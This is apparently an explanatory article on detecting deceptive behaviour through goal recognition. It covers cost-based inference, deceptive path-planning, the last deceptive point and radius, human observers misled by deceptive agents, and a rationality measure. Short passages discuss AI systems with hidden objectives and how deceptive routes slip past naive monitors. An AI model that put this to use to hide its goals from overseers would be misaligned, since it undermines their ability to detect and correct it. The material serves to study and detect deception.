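# Detecting deceptive behaviour: what an observer can infer about a hidden goal or reward

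## What the observer sees and what it wants to know

Detecting deceptive behaviour means inferring from an agent's actions whether it is trying to mislead its observer and what goal it is really pursuing. Both agent and observer may be a person, a robot, a program or an AI model. Much of the theory comes from goal recognition, a branch of artificial intelligence in which an observer sees part of an agent's behaviour and assigns probabilities to a list of candidate goals. Work on deceptive agents grew out of this field and mostly uses its methods in reverse. For example, *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (2021) inverts a standard goal-recognition method to find behaviour that makes the method give wrong results.

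### A convoy with three destinations

A convoy is carrying a VIP from a depot to an airport, a hospital or a port. An observer tracks the convoy and wants to know its destination before it arrives. The example is adapted from *Deceptive Path-Planning* (Masters and Sardina, 2017), in which there are five possible destinations and the observer is an assassin's controller. Masters and Sardina look for a route that protects the VIP, but the mathematics is the same whichever side is malicious, so it also applies to a police analyst tracking a smuggler.

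Suppose the road forks ten minutes out of the depot. The south road reaches a crossroads after ten more minutes, with the hospital ten minutes to one side and the port ten minutes to the other. The north road reaches the airport twenty minutes from the fork. A coast road branches off it five minutes before the airport and reaches the port in twenty-five minutes. Every destination is thirty minutes from the depot by the quickest route, but a convoy that goes to the port by the north and coast roads takes fifty.

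The *state* here is the convoy's position, an *action* is the road it takes next, the *cost* of an action is the number of minutes it takes, and the *goal* is the place where the convoy intends to stop. Masters and Sardina need little more than a set of locations, the roads between them and a cost for each road. The convoy's *policy* is its rule for choosing a road at each position, possibly at random.

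A goal specifies only an end point, while a *reward function* assigns a number to every state and action. The observer assumes that the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can over time. For example, "Reach the port quickly" becomes a reward of −1 for each minute until the convoy stops at the port. A reward function can also express preferences that a destination can't, such as a penalty for crossing a weak bridge or a bonus for every minute during which the observer expects the convoy to go to the wrong place.

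A *Markov decision process*, the standard model of sequential choice, consists of states, actions, rewards and the probability of each next state given the present state and action. "Markov" means that the past affects what happens next only through the present state. So if a convoy profits from the observer's mistakes, the state has to include what the observer currently believes as well as the convoy's position.

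### Unaware, helpful or hostile

How much the observer can infer from a turn depends on the agent's attitude towards being observed. Kautz (1991), in *A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition and its Implementation*, adopted two terms from Cohen, Perrault and Allen. In *intended* recognition, the observer can assume that the agent arranges its actions to make its purpose clear. In *keyhole* recognition, the observer cannot assume this, because the agent acts without regard to the observer. Masters and Vered (2021), in *What's the Context?*, a survey of the assumptions behind goal recognition, add the *adversarial* or deceptive setting, where the agent obscures its intentions or implies one goal while pursuing another.

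A drone filming the convoy from high altitude is a keyhole case, and *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (2025) uses almost the same example. The recognition is intended if the drivers want the traffic police to clear the road ahead, since they then have reason to commit early to a route that only one destination explains. An adversarial convoy instead keeps to a route that several destinations could explain. *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments* (2018) treats helping and hiding as variants of one planning problem. The helpful agent chooses actions that leave few goals consistent with what the observer sees, and the hiding agent chooses actions that leave several.

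Masters and Vered point out that these settings describe what the observer assumes about the agent, which may be wrong. A *naive observer* always assumes the keyhole setting, in which the agent is unaware of being observed. This assumption was long standard in research, and the survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) reports that the vast majority of methods at the time made it. A hostile agent can corrupt the observations as well as mislead the observer about what they mean. In *Probabilistic Plan Recognition for Hostile Agents*, Geib and Goldman (2001) drop the assumption that the observer sees every action, and they warn that an observer facing a hostile agent must also question whether the reports it receives are true.

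### Hiding the real, showing the false

The usual vocabulary for what a hostile agent does comes from Barton Whaley and J. Bowyer Bell, who studied deception in war and conjuring. In Whaley's account, summarised in the National Research Council's *In the Mind's Eye* (1991), every deception has two parts: *dissimulation*, which hides what is real, and *simulation*, which shows something false. Dissimulation can take the form of masking, repackaging or dazzling, and simulation the form of mimicking, inventing or decoying. Whaley sorted an exhaustive list of magic tricks into the nine possible pairings of a hiding form with a showing form. The Council noted that it had yet to be shown that independent judges would sort them the same way.

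Masters and Sardina define simulation and dissimulation by the probabilities the observer assigns to the possible goals. A step is truthful if the observer, having seen it, considers the real goal more probable than any other. Otherwise the step is deceptive. Dissimulation occurs when the real goal does not seem more probable to the observer than every other goal, and simulation occurs when some false goal seems more probable than the real one. Simulation therefore always involves dissimulation, but an agent can hide its goal without making a false one seem more probable.

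Suppose a convoy is bound for the port, but the observer thinks it could also be going to the airport or the hospital. If the observer gives each destination a probability of one third, the convoy is hiding its goal without suggesting a false one. Shannon entropy, the usual measure of uncertainty, is then 1.58 bits, the maximum for three options. If the convoy has gone north and the observer now gives the airport 0.7, the port 0.2 and the hospital 0.1, the false goal leads the real one by 0.5, which is Masters and Sardina's measure of simulation. But the entropy has fallen to 1.16 bits, so an observer who relies on their own confusion as a warning of deception could miss it. Daniel and Herbig, whose work the National Research Council also reports, distinguished deceptions that increase ambiguity from those that decrease it, and the second kind leaves the observer feeling better informed than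 before.

Under these definitions, if the starting probabilities are equal, every journey begins with a deceptive step, even that of an honest convoy on the stretch of road that all three routes share. Masters and Sardina measure the effect on the observer, regardless of intention.

### Four questions

Somebody who asks whether an agent is "really" after what it seems to be after may want any of four things:

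- whether the behaviour is deceptive;
- which candidate goals the behaviour rules out;
- which goal the agent is pursuing;
- what reward function lies behind the behaviour.

Answering one of these questions often leaves the others open. If the convoy goes south at the fork and is driving sensibly, the observer can rule out the airport but still cannot choose between the hospital and the port. In a similar example from Kautz, a man may be out to hike, hunt, rob a bank or cash a cheque, and the observer learns that he has picked up a gun. The observer can then rule out hiking and cashing a cheque, but not hunting or robbery. Even this inference assumes that the observer's list of plans is complete. If the man then goes to a bank, the observer can infer robbery only by also assuming that all his actions belong to a single plan, since he might be cashing a cheque on his way to a hunting trip.

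If the convoy had false number plates, the observer could infer that somebody is hiding something, but not where the convoy is going. Geib and Goldman work through a comparable case from computer security, in which the observer has only two reports, one of a break-in and one of deleted event logs. The deletion suggests that an intruder is hiding evidence of the break-in. The observer can also infer, from the usual order of an intrusion, that there was an unseen scan before the break-in and an unseen clean-up after it. Allowing for up to three unseen actions, their program finds nine complete sequences that fit the reports, and calculates that theft and vandalism are equally likely.

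Suppose a convoy goes north, then takes the coast road and stops at the port. An observer who sees the whole route then knows the destination. As Masters and Sardina remark, a path ends truthfully because the agent arrives. The observer still doesn't know whether the northern leg was meant to mislead. Nor does it know the reward function, because the same route could come from a convoy that cares only about travel time and took a wrong turn, one that fears a bridge on the south road, or one that values misleading the observer.

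Behaviour can also count against every candidate goal and leave the real one unknown. Masters and Sardina (2019), in *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents*, imagine a cook who must be making fried eggs, boiled potatoes or chicken soup, but who starts heating the oven, which helps with none of them. The observer can call this behaviour irrational relative to its list of goals without knowing what the cook is making.

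### What else looks like a detour

In the same work Masters and Sardina give three reasons why an agent may seem less rational than the observer expected: it is deceiving, it is actually irrational ("mad or drunk"), or it has costs that the observer did not foresee. Masters and Vered add a warning about the word "noise", which researchers use both for observations of things that never happened and for clumsy behaviour that did. They recommend keeping it for the former, since a method that copes with a faulty camera need not cope with a bad driver. For the convoy's trip to the port by the coast road, the candidates look like this:

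| Explanation | What happened | What would speak for it |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | The camera at the fork recorded the wrong convoy | A second camera disagrees |
| Error | The driver missed the turn | Other trips to the port mostly go south |
| Limited planning | The navigator looks only one junction ahead | The same kind of mistake at other forks |
| Unusual preference | The convoy avoids a bridge on the south road | It goes south once engineers strengthen the bridge |
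| Deception | The convoy wants the observer to expect the airport | It goes north when it expects an audience, and south when it does not |

All the evidence in the last column comes from outside the single trip. Observing more trips helps only sometimes. If the deceptive convoy cannot tell when anyone is watching, it has reason to go north every time. If it does, the observer cannot distinguish it from the bridge-avoider by their trips alone, however many it sees.

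Error is the easiest of these to put a number on. The common model is *Boltzmann-rational* choice, in which an agent usually takes the better action but sometimes a worse one, and better actions are exponentially more likely. Write Q(s, a) for the total reward that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and carries on sensibly from there. Then

P(a | s) = exp(β·Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β·Q(s, b)),

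where the sum runs over all the actions b available in that state, and β, which is never negative, sets how reliably the agent picks the better one.

At the fork, a convoy bound for the port has 20 minutes left if it goes south and 40 if it goes north, so the two values of Q are −20 and −40. With β at 0.1 per minute, the weights are e^−2 ≈ 0.135 and e^−4 ≈ 0.018, so the chance of going south is 0.135 / (0.135 + 0.018), or 88%, and the chance of mistakenly going north is 12%. With β at 0.2, the chance of that mistake falls below 2%, and with β at zero, both directions are equally likely. Whether a northward turn is an ordinary mistake or a serious anomaly therefore depends on β, which the observer often has to guess. Because the probabilities depend only on β multiplied by the gap in Q, this one choice cannot distinguish a careful driver with mild preferences from a careless one with strong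 preferences, an example of the wider ambiguity of rewards.

Boltzmann errors are independent, so at β = 0.1 the probability that they would produce ten northward turns in ten trips to the port is below one in a billion. The observer could then dismiss slips as the explanation, but it could not yet infer deception, because the bridge explains the ten turns just as well.

*AI Deception* (2025), a survey of deceptive behaviour in AI systems, tries to define deception without referring to intention. It counts a signal as deceptive if the receiver forms a belief that conflicts with the sender's own, acts reasonably on that belief, and the action benefits or could benefit the sender. The hard case is a language model that invents a citation, which may be a plain error, an error that happens to get the user's approval, or a habit the model acquired because it gets approval. The survey lists three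 observable signs of the habit: the signal becomes more likely as it becomes more useful to the system, it recurs in similar contexts, and controlled interventions show that it changes what the receiver believes and does.

These tests are good, and better than guessing at a machine's state of mind. But the test of usefulness assumes that the observer already knows what benefits the system, which is close to knowing its reward function. That assumption is fairly safe for a model trained on user approval. But if a system may have a hidden objective, an aim that shapes its behaviour and that it does not disclose, the observer still has to find out what benefits it.

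### What the observer has to work with

Everything so far depends on how much access the observer has. With the least access, it sees a single *trajectory*, the sequence of states and actions from one run, often with gaps. Classical goal recognition works from this kind of data. *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (2026) notes that the standard methods assume near-optimal behaviour and usually treat one episode at a time.

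With many trajectories, the observer can estimate how often and under what circumstances the convoy goes north. But an adversary that meets the same observer repeatedly can learn too.

The full policy contains more information than any finite set of journeys, because it gives the probability of each action in every state, including states the convoy has never reached. But it does not state the convoy's goal. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* distinguishes policy reconstruction, which predicts what the agent will do in a given situation, from plan recognition, which is meant to identify what the agent is trying to bring about. An observer could know that the convoy always goes north at the fork without knowing why.

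Finally, the observer may be able to intervene. It can move to a better vantage point or set up a test. It can also alter the environment so that any agent in it must show its goal early, a problem researchers call goal recognition design. Closing the coast road is a modest example. If a convoy bound for the port drives north to the branch to suggest that it is going to the airport, it then has to turn round and come back, so the feint adds thirty minutes to its journey instead of twenty.

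## Inferring the goal as if the agent were honest

An observer that assumes the agent is honest can infer its goal from the costs of its actions. An efficient agent's actions should waste little as steps toward its real goal, and more as steps toward other goals. *Cost-based goal recognition* uses this difference to assign a probability to each possible goal. Ramírez and Geffner set out the standard version in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (2010). Older methods compared an agent's actions with a library of known plans, but this one needs only a list of the possible actions with their costs and an ordinary planning program that finds the lowest-cost way to each goal.

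A year earlier, the same researchers had published a stricter method, which kept a goal only if some optimal plan for it contained the observed actions. A single wasted step could eliminate every candidate. In the researchers' example, an agent crosses an 11 by 11 grid with six possible destinations, and its route is not the shortest to any of them, so the stricter method would reject all six. The 2010 method ranks the destinations instead. After the eleventh step, the real destination ranks first without a tie, although others ranked first earlier.

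### From costs to probabilities

For a goal G and a record O of observed actions, the calculation runs as follows:

1. Find the cheapest plan for G that contains the observed actions in the right order. Other actions may come between them, so the record can have gaps.
2. Find the cheapest plan for G that does not contain them.
3. Subtract the second cost from the first to get the *cost difference*, Δ.
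4. Convert Δ into the likelihood of the observations if G is the goal: P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + exp(β·Δ)).
5. Multiply each likelihood by the prior probability of its goal, then scale the results so that they add up to 1.

As in the earlier model of error, β sets how strictly the observer expects the agent to avoid waste. When Δ is zero, the likelihood is one half. It falls towards 0 as the observed actions become more wasteful for G and rises towards 1 as avoiding them becomes more wasteful.

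Suppose the observer sees the convoy at the branch where the coast road leaves the north road, 25 minutes from the depot. A trip to the port through this point takes 50 minutes, against 30 by the quickest route, so Δ is 20. To reach the hospital, the convoy would have to turn round and drive for 35 minutes, which makes the whole trip 60 minutes and Δ 30. Every route to the airport passes the branch, so the travel time for a plan that avoids it counts as infinite. Δ is then minus infinity and the likelihood is 1. With equal priors and β at 0.1 per minute, the probabilities are 86% for the airport, 10% for the port and 4% for the hospital.

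The formula is an approximation because it compares only the best plan that contains the observed actions with the best plan that doesn't, and ignores how many plans of each kind there are. Ramírez and Geffner give the example of a goal with four plans tied for best, only one of which contains the observed actions. Those actions should have a probability of one in four, but the formula gives them one in two. The method also assumes that actions have predictable effects and that the observer knows exactly where the agent started.

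Under those assumptions, the method works well on honest agents. The 2010 tests covered six domains, with 15 problems for each combination of domain and record length. In one domain, an agent stacks lettered blocks to spell one of 20 words. When the observer saw only a tenth of the actions, the real word was always among the most probable, but on average six words tied for most probable. With the full record, the average fell to 1.13. In a computer-intrusion domain with 15 possible goals, an average of only 1.8 goals tied for most probable after a tenth of the actions.

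Those results depend on finding optimal plans, which took about twenty minutes per problem in the block-stacking domain when the record was short. A faster program that stopped at the first plan it found took under a minute, but with the same short records it never ranked the real word among the top candidates. None of these agents was trying to mislead anyone, so an observer can get the goal wrong just by miscalculating what an efficient agent would do.

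### The start and the current position are enough

For navigation the calculation can be much simpler. In 2017 Masters and Sardina, in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition for Path-Planning*, replaced the plan that avoids the observations with the cheapest plan of any kind. They proved that Δ stays the same unless every cheapest route to the goal passes through the observed places. For the convoy at the branch, this changes only the airport:

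| Destination | Quickest trip | Quickest trip through the branch | Δ | Likelihood | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airport | 30 min | 30 min | 0 | 0.50 | 75% |
| Port | 30 min | 50 min | 20 | 0.12 | 18% |
| Hospital | 30 min | 60 min | 30 | 0.05 | 7% |

Ramírez and Geffner had considered this simpler formula but rejected it because, they argued, a goal that makes the observed action necessary predicts it better than a goal that merely permits it. Masters and Sardina reply that such cases are rare, and none arose in their randomly generated problems. They also found that the original formula returned no probabilities in mazes with a single route, because their program could not handle an infinite cost difference.

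The second complaint is about arithmetic, since the likelihood tends to 1 and a programmer can enter that value directly. Rarity depends on the map. An open grid may have thousands of equally short routes between two points, but a road network often has one, as with the airport. Still, the simpler formula ranks the convoy's three destinations in the same order.

The next simplification is more surprising. Whatever the convoy has spent to reach its current position, it has spent the same amount whichever goal it has. That amount cancels when the observer compares goals, so for ranking them it is enough to calculate

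Δ = cost(current position → goal) − cost(start → goal).

At the branch, this gives −25 for the airport, −5 for the port and +5 for the hospital, which are the figures in the table minus the 25 minutes already driven. The order is the same, but if the observer puts these figures straight into step 4, the probabilities flatten to 48%, 32% and 20%. Masters and Sardina noticed this flattening in their own results and corrected it by adding a constant to every difference.

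An observer can now calculate the ranking for every point on the map before the agent appears. Airport security staff concerned about one boarding gate could watch only the places where that gate would be the most probable destination. Speed also matters in robotics, where planning one collision-free movement may take minutes. *Real-time goal recognition using approximations in Euclidean space* (2023) builds on the original method and the simplified one, and avoids calling a planner while the robots are moving.

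But the cancellation also removes evidence. If two convoys are now in the same place, the observer ranks their possible goals identically, even if one came straight from the depot and the other drove in circles for an hour. The wasted hour counts equally against every goal, so it doesn't affect the ranking, although it may be the best sign that something is wrong. Masters and Sardina later designed a rationality measure that keeps this information.

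### How a decoy collects evidence

Suppose the convoy is going to the port but drives north to make an observer think it is going to the airport. For the first ten minutes after the fork, each minute of driving brings the airport a minute closer and puts the port a minute further away, so the gap between their cost differences widens by two minutes. The gap stops growing at 20 minutes, because from that point the coast road is the quicker way to the port and the convoy gets closer to both destinations at the same rate.

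The naive observer's calculation is correct if the convoy cares only about travel time. Such a convoy would rarely go north to reach the port, so the northward turn would be evidence for the airport. But if this convoy gains something when the observer infers the wrong destination, it is willing to spend the twenty extra minutes, and the formula counts them as evidence against the port.

Assuming the agent is more efficient makes the mistake worse. If the observer raises β from 0.1 to 0.2, the probability it assigns to the airport at the branch rises from 75% to 96%. An observer that allows for inefficient driving is harder to mislead with one long detour, but it learns less from an honest convoy.

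### The last deceptive point

The convoy eventually has to go to the port. In *Deceptive Path-Planning*, Masters and Sardina define the *last deceptive point* as the last place on a route where the real goal does not rank strictly first. After that point, the real goal ranks first for the rest of the route.

*Path completion* measures how far an agent has progressed towards its goal when the deception ends, so that routes of different lengths can be compared. It is the cost of the quickest trip from start to goal minus the cost remaining at that point. An agent that circles a decoy for hours deceives for longer, but its path completion doesn't increase, because it is no closer to its goal when the deception ends.

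The convoy's two routes to the port differ in this way. On the northern route, the airport seems the most likely destination until the convoy has driven ten minutes along the coast road, where the airport and the port are both fifteen minutes away. The deception has lasted 35 minutes out of 50, and path completion is 15 minutes. On the direct southern route, the hospital and the port seem equally likely until the crossroads, which is ten minutes from the port. Ties count as deceptive, so path completion there is 20 minutes. The honest southern route conceals the destination until the convoy is closer to it, without adding travel time, but it can't make the observer confident in the wrong destination.

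There is a limit to how close to the goal any of this can continue. Write

- a for the cost from the start to the real goal,
- b for the cost from the start to the decoy,
- c for the cost between the real goal and the decoy,
- d for the cost from the agent's current position to the real goal.

The real goal ranks above the decoy when d − a is less than the cost from here to the decoy minus b. If the agent is close to the real goal, it can't also be very close to the decoy. Going from the real goal back to the agent's position costs d, and going from the real goal to the decoy by that way can't be cheaper than c. So the decoy is at least c − d away. The real goal is therefore certain to lead if

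d − a < (c − d) − b, which rearranges to d < (c + a − b) / 2.

Masters and Sardina use the term *radius of maximum probability* for the distance from the real goal at which the lead can first change. If the two goals are 10 apart, and the start is 20 from the real goal and 18 from the decoy, the formula gives (10 + 20 − 18) / 2 = 6. On the road between the goals, a position 6 from the real goal is 4 from the decoy. The cost differences there are 6 − 20 and 4 − 18, both −14, so the two goals tie. The real goal leads at any position closer to it.

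With several decoys, the observer repeats the calculation for each one and takes the smallest result. For a convoy bound for the port, the airport gives 15 minutes and the hospital gives 10, so the radius is 10 minutes. The calculation needs no probabilities, and *Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains* (Masters and Sardina, 2019) extends it from grids and networks to continuous space. On a map with few locations, the formula gives only a lower bound, since the goals may not tie at any actual location.

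An observer can use the radius to work out how much warning it is sure to get. If guards need twelve minutes to reach the port, a ten-minute radius isn't enough. The formula gives a radius of zero when the real goal lies on the quickest route to the decoy, because b then equals a + c. In that case, the observer may learn nothing useful until the agent stops.

### When the radius fails

The guarantee holds only for an observer that ranks goals by cost difference and starts with equal priors. If the observer's prior strongly favours the hospital as the convoy's destination, it can still rank the hospital first inside the radius.

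Costs must also be the same in both directions, because the derivation uses d for the trip to the real goal and back. In the example with a radius of 6, if a one-way road puts the agent 4 from the real goal but only 1 from the decoy, and the trip from the real goal to the decoy still costs 10, the cost differences are −16 for the real goal and −17 for the decoy. The decoy therefore looks more probable even though the agent is well inside the supposed radius.

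The observer's list of possible goals also has to include the real one. If the convoy is going to an unlisted warehouse beside the port, the observer may rate the port as the most likely goal throughout the journey and end up confident in the wrong answer.

Finally, the agent must end at its goal. Masters and Sardina assume in a footnote that the observer sees the agent remain there after it arrives. If a convoy drives into the airport and straight out again, a human watcher knows at once that the airport was not the destination. The standard formula cannot account for this, so it ranks the airport as the most likely goal until the convoy reaches a point where another goal ranks higher.

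Many agents never reach a final goal. A haulage firm, for example, might earn a little more for each delivery to the port than for each delivery to the hospital, and serve both indefinitely. The radius exists because the remaining cost to the real goal has to fall to zero while the decoy stays some distance away, and a continuing reward has no such endpoint. The firm can give up a little income on every trip to keep its preference unclear, and resume the pretence after any trip that gives something away. No single trip forces it to reveal its preference, though its behaviour over many months may still favour one reward function over another.

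In *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning*, Liu, Yang, Miller and Masters found that their agents misled an observer more easily in the game Pacman than in path-planning, which fits this account. They attribute the difference to the single reward at the destination in path-planning, which gradually leaves only one plausible goal, but they did not test that explanation separately.

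### Tests on routes designed to mislead

Masters and Sardina tested the theory on 50 problems using two computer-game maps, each problem with three extra candidate destinations. They compared the shortest route with several kinds of deceptive route and stopped each one at the radius, because all routes are truthful beyond it. Then they ran Ramírez and Geffner's method at intervals and counted the routes that were deceptive at each point:

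| Kind of route | Mean cost | Deceptive 10% of the way to the radius | At 50% | At 90% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest, no deception intended | 215.9 | 78% | 40% | 22% | 12% |
| Visits a decoy first | 375.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Heads for a point where two goals tie | 245.2 | 92% | 76% | 62% | 74% |
| Avoids every truthful step | 248.7 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last row suggests that an observer who looks for long, pointless detours could miss deception. These routes misled the naive observer all the way to the radius and were only 15% longer than the shortest ones. Routes that visited the decoy first were 74% longer and misled the observer no better. The top row shows that most honest routes also count as deceptive early on, so a monitor that raised an alarm whenever the real goal failed to rank first would flag most honest routes as well as deceptive ones.

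The two 100% scores confirm that the planning worked, but they don't measure how well the routes would mislead other kinds of observer, because the routes were planned against the same kind of observer that then judged them. Masters and Sardina think a naive observer is a reasonable model for a first encounter, but they expect an observer that meets the same agent repeatedly to adapt.

Liu and colleagues compared an honest agent with an ambiguous agent, which kept several goals plausible, and two agents that mixed in movement useful for no goal. On 50 maps, they measured how far the strongest false goal led the real one in a naive program's estimates, averaged over each journey. The honest agent scored −0.24 and the ambiguous agent −0.16. The two agents with useless movement scored −0.13 and −0.009. The second gave this movement more weight (0.5 in the paper's description of the design, 0.6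 in its results).

All four averages are negative, so even for the most deceptive agent, the real goal was on average very slightly ahead. Deception mainly shrank its lead. The evidence for the ambiguous agent is rather weak (p = 0.04 in one of three comparisons). The evidence for the strongest version of pointless movement is much better (p < 0.001), but some of its journeys were more than four times as long as the honest ones.

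### People who expected deception

In the same study, the researchers then replaced the program with human observers. Four agents each produced one route on each of 40 path-planning maps, and the researchers cut these 160 routes off at 25%, 50% and 75% of their length to make 480 partial routes. They recruited 69 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small tasks for pay, and showed each of them 38 partial routes chosen at random. The participants, who knew that the agent might be hiding its destination, estimated how likely each possible destination was.

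Participants did poorly despite the warning. Their accuracy was close to chance after they had seen a quarter of the route, and overall they did worse than the naive program, even when the agent was honest. The deceptive agents had a larger advantage with five possible destinations than with three. With three destinations, participants who had seen 75% of the route did slightly better on the ambiguous agent than on the honest one, but the gap was under three percentage points, and Liu and colleagues regard it as noise.

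Early in the journey, participants on average rated some false destination above the honest agent's real one. The researchers suspect that people who expected a trick took an honest move towards one place as a sign that the agent was going somewhere else. With the deceptive agents, participants still rated false destinations above the real one 75% of the way through the journey, by which point the naive program usually rated the real one highest.

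The experiment can't show whether suspicion made people worse, because every participant received the warning and there was no unsuspecting group to compare them with. The program could also calculate shortest routes exactly, while the participants had to judge them by eye, an advantage unrelated to trust. Participants earned US$4 for about eleven and a half minutes' work, with no penalty for a wrong guess, so a professional analyst with more at stake might do better. Still, telling people to expect deception clearly isn't a method of detecting it. Observers that instead reason about *why* an agent would deceive need a model of the agent's incentives.

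### Seeing everything and still getting it wrong

The participants saw only part of each route, but Masters, Kirley and Smith (2021), in *Extended Goal Recognition*, argue that people can hold on to a false belief even after seeing the whole route. Their model aims to predict which goal a human observer will *believe* the agent has, which may differ from the goal the evidence supports. They cite an experiment by Vered, Kaminka and Biham in which people ruled out goals too quickly, committed to one too early and kept believing in it after another should have seemed more probable.

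The model reproduces this stubbornness partly by changing the prior. Ramírez and Geffner's method starts from the same priors each time it recalculates. Masters and colleagues instead use the probabilities from one observation as the priors for the next, and they convert cost differences to weights with the simpler formula exp(−β·Δ). In the grid walk with six destinations, a false destination then remains more probable than the real one even after the agent has reached it.

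The convoy example shows how this can happen. Suppose the observer sees the convoy ten minutes up the north road, then at the branch, then ten minutes along the coast road, and finally at the port. With β at 0.1, an observer who applies the original equal priors to the last sighting gives the port a probability of 84%. If the observer instead uses each result as the prior for the next sighting, it ends up giving the airport 73% and the port 27%, even though the convoy is already at the port.

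Masters and colleagues present carrying the prior forward as the more careful use of probability. It may describe how people think, but it is wrong as inference, because each new cost difference already includes all the earlier sightings. The observer therefore counts the northward drive at the first sighting and again at every later one, and this double counting makes the false belief persist. An observer that updated only on what each sighting added would reach the same 84% as before.

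Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, enters the model through β. The observer's confidence is

β = exp(cost(previous position → expected goal) − cost(current position → expected goal) − cost(previous position → current position)).

If the agent has taken the quickest route towards the expected goal, the exponent is zero and β is 1; otherwise β drops. The observer therefore gives full weight to moves that fit its existing belief and very little to surprising moves, which ought to correct it. For example, when a convoy expected at the airport turns off at the branch and drives ten minutes along the coast road, the exponent is 5 − 15 − 10 = −20, so the turn gets almost no weight.

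In one worked example, an agent zigzags between two false goals before going to its real goal. Under the standard method, with β fixed at 0.1, the most probable goal changes repeatedly, and the real goal ends up most probable at 49%. Under the extended model, the false goal the agent approached first reaches a probability of 96% by the fifth observation and is still at 96% when the agent arrives at the real goal, which has 4%.

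Attention and memory limit the evidence further. In the model, the observer takes in only one event at a time, even if several happen in full view. It picks the event with the highest product of *magnitude* (how noticeable the event is) and *relevance* (how well it fits an efficient plan for one of the known goals). The observer may therefore miss an event that fits none of these plans. Its memory of the events it does take in fades at each step, and it forgets an event once that memory falls below a threshold.

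Forgetting the start is especially damaging, because every cost difference is measured from there. If the observer's earliest memory of the convoy is ten minutes up the north road, it will take that point as the start. The branch lies on the quickest route from there to both the port and the airport, so the two goals tie when the convoy reaches the branch. Forgetting weakens a false belief here, but Masters and colleagues give an example in which it creates one, because the remembered part of a path points to a different goal from the whole path.

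*Extended Goal Recognition: Lessons from Magic*, a companion article by Masters, Smith and Kirley (2021), connects these mechanisms to stage magic. Magic is a good test of the idea because the audience expects deception and a successful trick deceives them anyway. In one card trick, the magician asks a spectator to memorise one of five cards, pockets a card and shows the remaining four, which do not include the memorised card. The trick works only if the spectator paid no attention to the other four cards. In another trick, the magician throws a ball in the air twice and only pretends to throw it a third time, and most people report seeing it leave his hand that time too.

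Magicians also strengthen a false belief by letting the audience glimpse something that seems to confirm it, preferably as if by accident. Masters and colleagues call these glimpses *convincers*. An observer tends to treat something the agent apparently didn't mean to show as independent evidence, even though the agent may have arranged it.

To quantify the combined effect, the article uses MindTrails, a game in which one player tries to connect two anchors on a board with red tokens and the other tries to work out which two. The tokens lie face down, so the second player has to remember their colours. After two turns of a worked game with six candidate pairs, a standard observer with perfect recall assigns the real pair a probability of 21%, the highest of the six. The extended model assigns 16% to the real pair and 30% to a false one. These figures are calculated from the model on the worst-case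 assumption that any token the observer has missed or forgotten may be red. Masters and colleagues had not yet run a formal experiment to check whether human players make the same mistakes.

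## Testing whether the behaviour fits any honest goal

Before inferring a deceiver's goal, an observer can check whether the behaviour would make sense for an honest agent with any of the possible goals. If it would not, as when a convoy drives in circles, the observer should become less sure of its conclusions. But Masters and Sardina showed in their 2019 work on irrational agents that Ramírez and Geffner's formula can give the leading goal a higher probability as the behaviour becomes less rational.

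### Why waste raises the leading probability

Their demonstration uses an 11 by 11 grid with three goals. The agent follows a shortest route partway to the first goal, then walks in loops that return it to the same cell. The loops favour no goal over any other, but the probability of the first goal rises with each one. With β at 0.1, it is 42.0% when the agent first reaches the cell, 46.6% on the second visit, 47.9% on the third and 48.2% on the tenth.

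The cause is the 1 in the denominator of the likelihood, 1 / (1 + exp(β·Δ)). When the agent has wasted no effort on the way to the leading goal, exp(β·Δ) is also 1, so the extra 1 halves that goal's likelihood. It hardly affects the other goals, whose exponentials are large. As the agent wastes more effort, every exponential grows until the extra 1 has little effect on any goal, so it no longer puts the leading goal at a disadvantage. All the likelihoods are then tiny, but the observer rescales them to add up to 1, which hides how badly every goal explains the behaviour.

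Suppose the convoy reaches the branch, where the simpler formula gives the airport 75%, and then circles for an hour. The cost differences rise from 0, 20 and 30 minutes to 60, 80 and 90, and the airport's probability rises to 84%. But the likelihood of the observed movements given the airport, still the best explanation, falls from 0.5 to about 0.0025. The final percentages do not show this 200-fold drop.

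Masters and Sardina proved that the same thing happens whenever one route is less efficient than another by the same amount for every goal. They call such a route *uniformly less rational*. Loops are one example, and a zigzag that makes equal progress towards all the goals is another. The journal version, *Expecting the unexpected*, adds that the effect begins with the slightest inefficiency but may become noticeable only when the agent is highly irrational. For the convoy, no amount of circling could raise the airport's probability above about 84%. So the rise is limited, and the worse fault is that the probability never falls.

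A second example shows how misleading this can be. An agent sets off towards the first goal, veers away, and wanders between the three. With β at 1, the leading goal at five successive points is:

- the first, at 97%;
- the third, at 98%;
- the second, at 61%;
- the first again, at over 99%;
- the third again, at 61%.

The near-certain results contradict each other, and the formula does not account for this. An observer who acted on any one of them would soon have to reverse the decision.

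Masters and Sardina also examined a formula from Vered and colleagues, which scores each goal by a ratio instead of a difference. It divides the cost of the lowest-cost plan for the goal by the cost of the lowest-cost plan that includes the observed behaviour. Its probabilities go wrong in a different way. As the agent wastes more effort, the ratio shrinks most slowly for the goal that was furthest away at the start, so that goal eventually gets the highest probability wherever the agent is. In the grid, when an agent has only looped back to its starting point twice, the formula already gives the furthest goal a probability of 37%, although the agent has made no progress towards any goal.

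### The rationality measure

That ratio makes a poor probability but a useful warning. Masters and Sardina calculate it for every goal and keep the largest value, which they call the *rationality measure*:

R = max over all goals G of cost(start → G) / cost(start → G through the observed behaviour).

R is 1 if the behaviour is optimal for at least one candidate goal, and drops below 1 only if the agent has wasted effort under every candidate goal. The observer therefore judges the agent by the most charitable interpretation. A cook who peels potatoes is wasting time if the dish is fried eggs, but R stays at 1 because boiled potatoes is also a candidate.

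The *self-modulating formula* then uses R to set β:

P(G | O) = k·exp(−β·Δ), with β = R^γ,

where k scales the probabilities so that they add up to 1, and γ is a positive number that sets how quickly confidence falls. Goals with unequal priors need their weights multiplied by those priors before the scaling.

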